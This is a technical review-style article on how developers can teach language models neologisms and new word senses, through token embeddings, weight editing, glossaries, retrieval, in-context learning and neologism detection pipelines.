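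Developers sometimes add tokens to finished models, usually for whole languages. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Liquid AI added about 62,000. The company first trained only the new vectors, on 600 billion tokens of text, and then the whole model, on another 400 billion. The new tokenizer uses 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4 times fewer for Thai. Adding a few dozen slang words would take far less training but save almost no tokens, so the only good reason to add them is to teach the model their meaning.

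### Training a single vector

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught coined words to Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, by training only the new words' vectors. Each prompt $x$ was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ... answer", with the coined word in the gap. The training data paired a chosen answer $y^+$, in which a strong model demonstrated the intended behaviour, such as flattering the user, with a rejected answer $y^-$ that reflected Gemma's normal behaviour. Each word had 2,100 examples, made from 700 questions. The training program looked for the vector $e$ that minimised the average of

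$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+ - r^-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta r^+\big), \qquad r^{\pm} = \log\frac{p_e(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probabilities before training and $p_e$ those with the current vector, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term favours a vector that raises the chosen answer's probability by more than the rejected one's. The second requires the chosen answer itself to become more likely. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign where the subtraction belongs, which is probably a misprint, since the method it adapts subtracts.)

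Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers each word closed. The average for seven words was 92 per cent. The one clear failure was a word for long answers, which scored 36 per cent. Training on the chosen answers alone, with the ordinary next-token loss, lowered the average to 70 per cent.

Gemma could often describe a new word's meaning, although no example had defined it. Instructions that another model wrote from these descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap. However, some of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, it offered "lack", yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16.

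The researchers also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a vector. On five of the words, this closed 46 per cent of the gap for Gemma, while the vectors closed 101 per cent. The vectors had an advantage, however, because each had 2,100 examples. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, closed 96 per cent of the gap, so a capable assistant may gain little from a trained vector.

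Training tended to make the new vectors unusually large, which could make them behave oddly in other sentences. To control this, Hewitt and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the loss:

$$0.1 \times \max(\lVert e \rVert - 1,\ 0)$$

It applies only when the vector's length, $\lVert e \rVert$, exceeds 1. They tested it together with more varied training prompts, including some that asked for the opposite of the coined word:

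| Training | Original wording (%) | Other wordings (%) | Two coined words at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt wording | 101 | 75 | 52 |
| Varied wordings | 94 | 96 | 76 |
| Varied wordings and the penalty | 106 | 105 | 54 |

Varied wordings helped most in getting the coined words to work in new prompts. The penalty improved results on requests with one coined word but undid most of the gain on requests with two.

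This is only indirect evidence about public slang, because the coined words stood for behaviours that Gemma could already produce, and the researchers could choose their meanings freely. A slang word has a meaning that other people have settled, often with a tone and a typical setting. Hewitt and colleagues also let the model read the new words but not write them, so a model with such a token for "angel shot" might explain the phrase but couldn't use the token to suggest one to somebody in danger.

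### How much a vector can hold

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, came closer to teaching vocabulary by training vectors on definitions and descriptions. One of their words was "recasting", a language teacher's term for repeating a pupil's sentence with the mistakes corrected. When simply asked to use recasting, Llama 3.1 recast only 17 per cent of the sentences that contained mistakes and openly corrected 78 per cent. A vector trained on eight definitions raised recasting to 62 per cent. Putting the definitions in the prompt raised it to 94 per cent, but the model also "corrected" 90 per cent of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54 per cent for the vector.

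They also trained a vector on a 35-page article about a fictional landmark, the Austral Tower in Montevideo. With this vector, the model described a famous tower associated with the city, but generated names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. A similar vector for the Eiffel Tower worked well because the model already contained the facts. This was an informal test with ten prompts per tower, but it suggests that a vector is better at retrieving information already in the model than at storing new details. A vector for "angel shot" might convey danger and a bar but leave out that the customer is speaking in code.

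The strongest argument for training only a new word's vector is that it does almost no harm to the rest of what the model has learned. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) taught models 100 invented words using sentences such as "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels". On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, training only the new vectors left the loss on Wikipedia text unchanged, while full fine-tuning raised it by 1.24 and LoRA by 8.36. Training only the vectors also gave the lowest loss on unseen sentences, at 3.79, compared with 4.40 for full fine-tuning and 7.63 for LoRA.

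The comparison exaggerates the advantage. A rise of 8.36 multiplies perplexity by more than 4,000, so the LoRA run had wrecked the model, and gentler training would presumably have done better. The lack of forgetting is more convincing, because text without the new words still passes through the same weights. A developer can also undo the update by deleting the vector. But "glor" was only a new name for broccoli, which the model already knew. Pethkar and colleagues likewise offer a theory for words that behave like a mixture of a few existing ones, in which the number of examples needed grows with the size of the mixture. Many neologisms are coined because no existing word or small mixture of words has the same meaning.

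### Generating a vector from examples

Training a vector for every new word takes time. Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024), in *CoLLEGe*, built a separate network that generates one directly from a few example sentences. It works as follows:

1. The program hides the new word in each sentence.
2. RoBERTa and one extra trained layer turn each sentence into a set of vectors.
3. The program averages these within each sentence and then across the sentences.
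4. Two further matrices convert the average into an input vector, for reading the word, and an output vector, for writing it.

Teehan and colleagues trained the network by generating vectors from some sentences containing a word and checking how well Llama 2, with its weights frozen, predicted other passages containing it. The first vectors were much too large, perhaps because every passage contained the new word, so training never penalized the network for making the word too likely. The researchers therefore added passages without the word.

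The method was tested on 200 slang terms, using tweets as examples. Given a definition, the model had to choose the matching term from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. With one tweet per term, the model scored 49 per cent using the generated vectors and 41 per cent when the tweets were in the prompt instead. With four tweets, the scores were 60 and 54 per cent. However, the prompts represented each term by a random vector, whereas a real prompt would contain its normal spelling. Newer models may also use such examples better than Llama 2 did.

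The generated vectors also missed details. From a sentence about a therapist treating migraines, the model defined "acupressure" as a substance that heals or soothes part of the body.

Later work has partly moved away from giving each new word its own vector. Minnow, the method in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, uses the same placeholder token for every new word. *Defragmenting Language Models* still creates vectors, but takes them from the layer where the model has combined the pieces of a split word. This helps only if the model already knows the word, as with Token Distillation.

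### Editing a stored answer

Model editing assumes that a model stores a fact in a place where a developer can find and change it. The best-known methods are ROME and its successor MEMIT. To find the place, researchers scramble the model's input about a subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. The right answer tends to return when they restore certain middle layers at the subject's last token.

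Inside such a layer, a matrix $W$ acts roughly like a table of keys and values. The earlier layers turn the subject into a key $k$, and multiplying by $W$ gives a value $v = Wk$ that carries information about it. To edit the fact, the program first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then solves for a change that links the subject's key $k^*$ to that value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(k^*)^{\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

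The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it means the edit disturbs their values as little as possible. ROME makes one such edit in one layer, while MEMIT solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. For "angel shot", the key would come from the token "shot" after "angel", and the new value would lead the model to answer about a call for help. Unlike fine-tuning, this kind of edit needs only a single statement of the new fact.

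The edited answer usually changes as intended, but its consequences often don't follow. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, reports results on RippleEdits, a test of how a change to one fact affects others. These are the scores, out of 1, for 100 separate edits about well-known subjects:

| What the questions test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit, a newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 0.19 | 0.21 |
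| Combining it with another fact (two types) | 0.26 and 0.00 | 0.48 and 0.00 |
| The same fact under another name for the subject | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Keeping other correct answers to the same question | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Keeping other facts about the subject | 0.22 | 0.60 |

AlphaEdit did much less damage than MEMIT, but models edited with it were hardly more likely to get the new fact's logical consequences right. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original RippleEdits study found that weight-editing methods got fewer than half of such consequences right and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models answered related questions better when they learned an update through a background story rather than as an isolated fact.

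These tests concern facts, but a word's meaning also has implications that an edited model can miss. For example, the model might correctly define "angel shot" as a coded request for help from bar staff, yet still recommend one to a customer who likes whiskey.

Editing can also harm unrelated knowledge. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single ROME edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 reduced its score for preserving other knowledge from 57 to 23. In longer series of edits, every method tested on that model eventually got worse, though at different rates.

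Standard checks can miss such damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits in sequence with the published settings, three did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even though every edit still appeared successful.

A more careful series of LoRA edits left the MMLU score of a Qwen 2.5 model unchanged but affected how the model used passages placed in the prompt. Anand measured how strongly the model preferred its own learned answer to the one in the passage. On facts that nobody had edited, this preference varied 36 per cent less from fact to fact after the edits, so the model distinguished less between passages it should rely on and those it shouldn't. This matters to developers who combine edits with search results or dictionary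 entries in the prompt.

Anand's main results and those on Llama 3.1 come from open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so they may not hold for the largest assistants. Users of Claude or GPT can't try these edits, because editing requires access to the weights.

### Two senses of one word

"Angel shot" is a fairly good candidate for a new token, because the phrase rarely means anything else and software can find it by its spelling. "Ice" is much harder because it already has a token and the model needs both meanings. If software replaced every "ice" with a new token for petrol cars, the model would misread sentences about winter roads. To replace only the uses that mean petrol cars, the software would first have to work out the sense of each one, which is the task the model was supposed to learn.

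An edit to "ice" raises a similar problem. Suppose the developer takes the key $k_{\text{car}}$ from sentences about chargers and links it to the new meaning. By the formula above, the layer's output for the frozen-water key $k_{\text{water}}$ then changes by

$$\frac{k_{\text{car}}^{\top}C^{-1}k_{\text{water}}}{k_{\text{car}}^{\top}C^{-1}k_{\text{car}}}\,\big(v^* - Wk_{\text{car}}\big)$$

The more the two keys overlap, the more the edit changes the old sense, as in Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgetting. An edit can therefore keep the two senses separate only if the model already represents them differently at the word "ice".

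A weight edit often can't tell whether "ice" means frozen water or a combustion-engine car. Most language models process text from left to right, so the key that triggers the edit reflects only "ice" and the words before it. The key can therefore reflect "charger" in "The only free charger has an ice in front of it", but not in "Ice at the charger again". ROME makes this harder by averaging the key over many unrelated openings so that the edit works in any context. That is sensible for the name of a new prime minister, but not for a word whose meaning depends on context.

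A developer could instead choose a target answer that includes both senses, defining "ice" as frozen water and then adding the electric-car sense. This might fix the definition, but the model would still have to choose one sense whenever it read or translated a sentence. AlphaEdit's perfect score for keeping other correct answers is encouraging, but that part of RippleEdits covers facts that are true together, such as the names of two siblings, and doesn't test whether a model can use context to choose the right sense.

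There seems to be little research on editing word senses. Lekkas, Schneider-Kamp and Augenstein (2020), in *Multi-Sense Language Modelling*, pointed out that common language models did not explicitly represent senses, and proposed a model that predicts both each word and its sense. *Word sense extension* (2023) gives different senses of a word separate artificial tokens, but trains a language model from scratch on the altered text. Neither method updates a deployed model. Until someone tests edits on words like "ice", fine-tuning on examples of both senses seems better, despite its side effects, because it at least trains the model to use the context.

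## Supplying definitions, examples and search results at the time of use

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and put a word's meaning in the prompt. This can't make the model forget anything, and a correction takes effect as soon as someone edits the text. But the right text has to reach the model, which is hardest to arrange when an old word has a new sense, because the word doesn't look like one that needs looking up.

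### Three ways to supply a meaning

The simplest method is to write a fixed glossary of terms and their meanings and have software put the whole list at the start of every conversation. Entries can be very short. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) tests translation into invented languages, and one of its prompts supplies a single dictionary line for "coral", with its equivalent, gender and part of speech, then asks for a translation of "the corals". An entry for "angel shot" would need more detail, including who says it, to whom, and why they don't ask for help openly.

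A glossary needs no trigger, because the model receives every entry every time. This makes it the most dependable method for a word like "ice", because the prompt includes the new sense even if nobody suspects that it matters. But a thousand entries of 50 tokens each add 50,000 tokens to every conversation, nearly all of them irrelevant to the user's question.

Retrieval keeps the list outside the prompt and adds only the entries that seem relevant:

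1. The developer stores the entries in a database, often with a vector that summarises the meaning of each.
2. When a message arrives, software looks for entries whose headword appears in it, or whose vector is close to the message's own.
3. The software adds the best few matches to the prompt, and the model answers.

Supplying an entry whenever its spelling appears in a message works well for "angel shot", but it also brings up the "ice" entry for every message about ice on winter roads. If one use of "ice" in a thousand refers to a car, the car sense will be wrong in 999 of every thousand lookups, so the entry should give both senses and the contexts in which each is likely.

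Matching by general similarity can miss the definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested retrieval on commercial contracts, which often define an ordinary word narrowly in one clause and use it in another. One contract limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, so a distributor who must report misuse of the Trademarks need not report misuse of other names. Only 29 to 44 per cent of the retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition. In the trademark example, a question about reporting misuse presumably resembles the reporting clause more than the definition.

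The third method lets the model decide:

1. The developer gives the model a search tool and explains in the prompt how to call it.
2. The model reads the user's message and either answers or writes a search query.
3. Software runs the query and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model answers or writes another query.

The model has to recognise that it may not know a word, because a lookup runs only if the model writes a query. Training can encourage lookups. In *Improving Low-Resource Translation with Dictionary-Guided Fine-Tuning and RL* (2025), a study of translation from Spanish into Wayuunaiki, an indigenous language of Colombia and Venezuela, reinforcement learning raised the average number of dictionary lookups from 2.13 to 3.94 each time the model used the tool. However, more lookups can't make up for missing or unsuitable entries. Only 10.4 per cent of the different Spanish words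 in the test had a dictionary entry, and only 16.3 per cent of those entries gave the translation that the reference used.

### How far an example or a search helps

Kim and colleagues compared a single example with web search, using only Korean words that appeared after each model's cutoff. Each model defined the words from their spelling alone, then with one real sentence containing the word, and then with its developer's own search tool. These are the percentages of exact definitions:

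| Model | Number of words | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15 | 17 | 52 |

The samples are small, with margins of error of up to about 14 points, but the gains from search are too large to be due to chance. Counting partly correct answers raises the scores with search by another 17 to 23 points, so GPT-5.6 sol got 93 per cent of the words at least partly right.

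Even after searching, no model exactly defined nine of the 46 words given to all three. Two of these nine had already been defined by at least one model from the example sentence, so an example can help when search results don't. Gemini, which did worst, also searched least. It made an average of 1.8 queries for every five words, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.6 sol and 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 5, though one query can cover several words. Three models are too few to show that more searching led to better answers, but this is an obvious thing for a developer to check.

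This test favored search. The prompt named each word and asked for its meaning, whereas a user who mentions an angel shot in passing gives the model much less reason to look it up. The list also includes only words that the researchers could document, many of them through web searches, so it would leave out a phrase that circulates mainly in private chats.

The evidence for example sentences is stronger because it covers more models. Across the 13 proprietary models, a single example sentence raised the share of later words defined exactly from 11.1 to 31.2 per cent. Blends gained most, probably because their spelling reveals so little of their meaning. The scores with an example are somewhat less reliable than those without one, because the grading model agreed with a human rater on 72 per cent of the definitions written from an example, compared with 91 per cent of those written from the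 word alone.

How much a sentence teaches depends on how many other meanings would fit it. "She ordered an angel shot" is no help at all, while a sentence in which the bartender then calls her a taxi and keeps her date talking gives most of the meaning away. Old words with new senses need stronger evidence. Suppose again that the old sense of "ice" is a thousand times as common as the new one, and that each example sentence is ten times likelier if "ice" means a car. If all the examples use the same sense and are otherwise independent, the odds after $n$ of them are

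$$\frac{P(\text{new sense})}{P(\text{old sense})} = \frac{1}{1000} \times 10^{n}$$

An ideal reader would need three such sentences just to reach even odds. An explicit definition establishes the meaning at once, if the model follows it.

### Training models to learn words from context

Early tests with invented words showed that models could use a supplied definition, but not very well. Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *WinoDict*, started from a well-known kind of puzzle about pronouns. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the model has to work out who "they" are. The researchers replaced "feared" with the made-up verb "plested" and supplied a definition. Without the definition the answer is a coin toss. They built 496 such items from two older sets of puzzles and tested several sizes of GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model. The table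 gives the percentage that the largest PaLM model answered correctly after five worked examples:

| Information about the key word | Invented word, first set | Old word with new meaning, first set | Invented word, second set | Old word with new meaning, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Definition | 78.6 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Synonym | 88.4 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 74.7 |

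With the original words, PaLM scored 95.6 and 85.8 per cent on the two sets. It did worse when the definition was given for a word it already knew than for an invented one. Synonyms helped more than definitions, though few neologisms have an exact synonym. The researchers got better results by placing the definition after the sentence and comparing how probable the whole text was under each reading. With the definition first, as a glossary would have it, PaLM scored only 72.2 per cent on the first set.

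The best current models have largely closed this gap, at least for simple redefinitions. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra used the stated meaning in 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 terra in 95 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, in 63 per cent. Developers who rely on a glossary should therefore test it on the model they plan to deploy.

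Other researchers had models infer a meaning when nobody supplies one. In *SLANG*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on recent entries from Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define slang, by asking them to explain each phrase from an example of its use. Their method, FOCUS, has four steps. The model first explains the phrase in its sentence. It then sees the sentence with the phrase hidden and suggests what could fill the gap. Next, it repeats this with the phrase still hidden and other details, such as people or places, changed. Finally, it combines the three answers. Hiding the phrase is a sensible way to handle opaque idioms such as "angel shot", because it stops the model from building a meaning out of the separate words.

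FOCUS raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 43.1 per cent with a plain question to 76 per cent. Asking the model to reason step by step had already raised it to 68.5 per cent, so the four steps in FOCUS added only 7.5 points beyond that. The scoring was also loose, because an answer counted as correct if a program rated it similar enough in meaning to any of several wordings of the reference definition. Such an answer can still miss the point of a joke or the force of an insult.

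*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* goes further and trains the skill itself. Its method, Minnow, works on groups of five sentences that share a word:

1. A program replaces the shared word with a placeholder, which is the same for every word.
2. It joins the sentences into one text, with a marker between them.
3. The model practises predicting each sentence from the ones before it.
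4. The program moves on to another word, so the model can't rely on having memorised the last one.

The researchers applied this to Llama-3 8B with about 15,800 words taken from a collection of children's books, transcribed conversations and encyclopedia articles. They trained only the embeddings of the placeholder and the marker. Such a small change suggests that Llama already had most of the ability and mainly learned when to apply it.

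| Test | Llama-3 8B | With Minnow |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a new sentence to one of four new words (%) | 78 | 87 |
| Telling apart new nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs (%) | 64 | 83 |
| Preferred when both wrote a new sentence (%) | 32 | 52 |
| Preferred when both wrote a definition (%) | 29 | 39 |

GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last two rows and judged the rest to be ties. The unmodified model may have been at a disadvantage in all four tests because it received the made-up word "dax" instead of the placeholder, and the spelling could have misled it.

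A small model trained from scratch in this way, on under 8 million tokens, correctly matched sentences to words 77 per cent of the time, almost as well as the unmodified Llama. A model can therefore learn to pick up a word from a few uses without training on enormous amounts of text, although this small model would be useless as an assistant.

Minnow has the same limit as giving each neologism its own token. Software can find "angel shot" by its spelling, but spelling doesn't distinguish the new sense of "ice" from the older ones. Minnow's placeholder also hides the clues to meaning in the parts of words such as "doomscrolling".

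### When a familiar word gives no reason to search

The experiments by Wu and Xiao explain why a model that chooses its own searches is likely to miss new senses. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms were invented words, some were common words with new meanings, and some kept their usual meaning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the terms without seeing any definitions, and these are the percentages they got wrong:

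| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on words they had never seen. Their errors also showed little sign of uncertainty. When DeepSeek answered each question ten more times with some randomness, it repeated 41 per cent of its original errors all ten times.

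Wu and Xiao measured how well a model's uncertainty distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, using a score where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. On common words with new meanings, DeepSeek's stated confidence scored 0.46 and disagreement among its repeated answers scored 0.56. A rule such as "search when unsure" would therefore have picked out these errors hardly better than chance. This is an inference, because Wu and Xiao did not give the models a search tool, but models would need some other signal to decide more reliably when to search.

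Asking a model to define the terms before it answers makes little difference. DeepSeek's accuracy was 70 per cent with no definitions, 71 per cent with definitions it wrote from its own knowledge, and 97 per cent with the original ones. The self-written definitions corrected 86 answers and made 79 correct answers wrong. If a model wrongly defines an angel shot as a cocktail, it will then answer using that definition.

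One remedy is for the developer to keep a list of words that have recently gained a new meaning and have the software look them up whenever they occur, instead of leaving the lookup to the model. The list would be far shorter than a full glossary, but somebody still has to notice each new meaning and add it, which is the slow part.

### When the old meaning persists

Supplying the definition doesn't remove the old meaning from the weights, and the two compete. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured the competition in 11 open models and variants with up to 9 billion weights. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model then has to give a word related to "doctor". The glossary calls for "forest", but the ordinary meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt defines a word with no strong link to either, such as "class", as "forest". The interference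 from the old meaning is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{class}}(\text{forest})}{P_{\text{class}}(\text{hospital})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{doctor}}(\text{forest})}{P_{\text{doctor}}(\text{hospital})}$$

where the subscript is the word that the glossary redefines. The average for glossary prompts was 2.06, which means that the old meaning cut the odds in favour of the defined answer by a factor of about eight. It was larger when the prompt presented the definition as the rule of a game. Outside a set of items that redefined words as their opposites, interference grew with the strength of the old association.

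A factor of eight often makes no difference that a user would notice. In the "doctor" example, one small model still rated "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". The interference matters in close cases, such as when the rest of a message also favours the old sense. It was smaller in larger models and in those with post-training, so it probably affects the leading assistants less than these figures suggest.

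The text after a definition can matter more than the definition itself. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights to interpret one word as another and then complete a sentence, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, after being told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model might have to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. On average, the instruction raised the probability of the newly assigned word from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 per cent.

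The researchers then put one sentence between the instruction and the test. A sentence that called a mouse a "letter" changed little, since it agreed with the instruction. An ordinary sentence about a mouse, which didn't mention the instruction, made the model favour "mouse" again. A sentence that used "letter" in its normal sense weakened the effect without reversing it.

Such sentences are common in real conversations. After a glossary entry for "ice", a user may well write "petrol car" in the next message and mention icy roads in the one after, and this model would then probably return to its usual wording. That isn't always a mistake, because people who call petrol cars "ices" still call them petrol cars too. The test also covered only one model, and it measured which word the model would write, not whether it could interpret "ice" in someone else's message. Still, it would be sensible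 to test a glossary on long conversations as well as on single questions.

When the same experiment left out the instruction, a sentence that called a mouse a "letter" had almost no effect on what the model wrote next, so an unexplained example may do little to give a familiar word a new meaning. The Korean models learned much more from one example, but Kim and colleagues had pointed to the word and asked for its meaning.

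Kim and colleagues found similar resistance in their test of how words are formed. A correct definition raised the proprietary models' average by only 3.3 points for words from before the cutoff, compared with 10.8 points for later words. They conclude that a model's prior analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct.

Much of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that a definition adds nothing if the model already knows the word. Kim and colleagues separated the earlier words by whether the model could already define them. Supplying the definition added 5.3 points for words it had been unable to define and 0.2 for those it had defined correctly. When three of the leading models also received the parts from which each word was made, they corrected only 20 to 31 per cent of the answers about earlier words that were still wrong with the definition alone. But many of those answers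 confused blends with abbreviations, or derived words with compounds, and human annotators disagree about the same cases. The results from Wang and from Goworek and Dubossarsky are better evidence that stored meanings interfere with supplied ones.

### Where the definitions come from

A model that follows definitions faithfully will also follow bad ones, which are common for slang. Mei and colleagues began with 7,220 Urban Dictionary entries that were recent enough for their test and kept 408. They removed 5,463, about three quarters, because the site's users had rated them poorly. They then removed 1,328 for hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate content and 21 because models seemed to know the phrase already.

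Votes are a crude filter because readers may reward an entry for being funny, and a private joke among friends can look the same as a phrase that thousands of people use. The content filter removes vulgar and hateful terms, which a moderation system needs. A safer rule is to accept an entry only when several unrelated people have used the phrase in the sense described, but this requires collecting real uses as well as definitions.

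Many phrases also have more than one sense. A dictionary that records only the American sense of "blazing" will lead a model to misread an angry British speaker, and a gaming community may use a word in a way that outsiders would not recognise. An entry therefore needs to record who uses the phrase, where, since when and in what tone. Wu and Xiao recommend keeping each definition's source and scope with it, and they warn against automatic paraphrases. On questions about the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, the original entries corrected 243 wrong answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, while short explanations that a model wrote from the same entries corrected 171 and made 58 wrong.

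Those Reddit figures are only suggestive. The model that wrote the questions had seen the original entries, which favors the entries' wording, and when two other models checked a sample of 20 questions, both supported the stored answer for only three. In the contract results, supplying the contract's own definition corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 terra's 320 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of a contract that the model couldn't see. Slang entries can have the same problem when they explain one meme by referring to another.

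Search reaches new material sooner than an edited dictionary does, but it can't find an explanation until somebody has written one. In a phrase's first weeks there may be only examples, and the model has to work out the meaning from them. Later, search can return outdated explanations, because pages stay online after a word's meaning or tone has changed, and a well-linked article from three years ago can rank above last month's usage. The date of a page is therefore worth including in the prompt along with its contents.

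Longer entries and more search results are not always better. In the test by Eisenschlos and colleagues, PaLM's accuracy on the first set of puzzles was 12 per cent lower, in relative terms, for the quarter of words with the longest definitions. Newer models handle long text much better, but irrelevant entries can still do harm. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that mentioning a word in a redefinition made the model somewhat more likely to write it, even where the new meaning didn't fit. A glossary of slang could make an assistant use that slang in its own answers. When shortening an entry, it makes sense to cut history and trivia before the conditions of use.

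### From understanding a word to using it

A definition specifies what a phrase refers to. People who use the phrase well also know which words usually go with it, how often is too often to use it, and who would sound ridiculous saying it. They learned this from hundreds of conversations, and a two-line definition given to a model contains almost none of it.

Suppose a glossary correctly defines "angel shot" and a user asks for a scene where a woman in a bar quietly asks for help. The model might have her say, "I'd like an angel shot, because I don't feel safe with this man." This fits the definition but defeats the purpose of the code. In a safety leaflet, a model could make the opposite mistake and tell readers to order an angel shot without warning them that many bars don't use the phrase and staff may not understand it.

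Minnow's sentences show a milder version of the problem. After four example sentences about the Hittites, with their name replaced by the placeholder, the model wrote that they were a people who had lived in the area of Turkey, which is true but only rearranges the examples. A second attempt falsely credited their alchemists with popularising the ouroboros, the symbol of a snake eating its own tail. The definitions were also incomplete. From a sentence about a disappointed collector, the model defined "swiz" as something that isn't genuine, leaving out the intention to deceive that the word implies.

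Training on new words did not always improve the writing. For words that stand for made-up mixtures of two familiar things, such as a cello and a bagpipe, GPT-4o chose the ordinary post-trained Llama's sentences 52 per cent of the time and those of its Minnow version 36 per cent of the time.

Supplying several real sentences along with the definition should help, since they show how the phrase is used, but the model may copy them. To test whether it has learned the usage, a developer could hold back some real uses, remove the phrase from them, and mix them with passages in which a fluent speaker would have chosen another word. If the model puts the new phrase in both kinds of passage, it has learned the meaning but not the usage. None of the experiments on supplied definitions included such a test. In the work by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 produced good translations for only 34 of the 64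 neologisms it had demonstrably learned, which suggests that a model could do poorly on the test even with a perfect definition.

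## Running frequent updates in a live service

People keep coining words while a service is running, and a definition can only help once somebody has noticed the word. To keep its assistant current, a company needs a routine for finding a new usage, settling what it means, deciding where to put it, testing the result, releasing it, and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. We can follow "angel shot" through these steps, and turn to "ice", the harder case, where the two differ. Most of the effort goes into noticing the right words and checking them, with computation a small part of the work.

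### Finding new words

Kim and colleagues automated the search for Korean. Their system, NEOTRACE, found 1,317 of the 4,271 words on their list by searching ordinary text, and the rest came from reference works. On its main collection of 12.8 million documents, it works as follows:

1. Three programs look for possible neologisms. One matches 44 common patterns of word formation, such as an ending that means "novice". Another looks for phrases that introduce a word, such as "the neologism X". The last collects unknown strings and unusual pairs of known words. Together they produce 3.9 million candidates, including names and typing errors.
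2. A classifier trained on known neologisms ranks the candidates, and the system keeps the top 2,000.
3. The system drops any candidate that appears on a list of 1.7 million established forms.
4. A language model reads dated examples, yearly counts and web results for each remaining candidate, and judges whether the expression was new around the year it first appeared. A model from another company rechecks the doubtful verdicts and a random tenth of the confident ones.

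The system accepted 386 of the 2,000 candidates, and 239 remained after Kim and colleagues merged them with words from their other sources. Agreement between the three programs was the best sign that a candidate was a neologism. Only 5 per cent of the candidates found by a single program were neologisms, compared with 24 per cent of those found by two and 76 per cent of those found by all three.

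A human annotator then judged 200 accepted words, half from this collection and half from web searches, and confirmed 95.5 per cent as neologisms. That is accurate enough to give an editor a useful short list. The annotator only had to decide whether each word was new, so this check did not test the system's definitions.

The check also doesn't cover the words that NEOTRACE missed. The system judged 2,000 candidates, or 0.05 per cent of the total. When Kim and colleagues tested the ranking on known neologisms they had held back, 78 per cent came in the top 100,000, so many real neologisms presumably rank too low for the system to judge.

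Kim and colleagues' method is particularly weak at finding idioms. They also ran an English version, which accepted 210 forms from Reddit comments and 160 from online news. It recovered 40 to 76 per cent of the single words on a list of known English neologisms but only 12 to 14 per cent of the multiword expressions, so it would quite likely have missed "angel shot". It also excluded anything that occurred fewer than five times, which keeps out typing errors but delays the discovery of a phrase that spreads mostly by word of mouth.

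The choice of text matters as much as the method. The Reddit comments yielded more slang and memes, and the news yielded more blends and compounds. A company that monitors only news sites will keep finding new words but miss most of the ones teenagers use. The mix of dialects and registers that Grieve and colleagues recommend for training text is therefore useful for monitoring too.

### Finding new senses

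NEOTRACE would discard "ice" immediately, because the word is in the dictionary. Kim and colleagues leave new senses to a separate field, lexical semantic change detection, which compares how people use a word in older and newer text.

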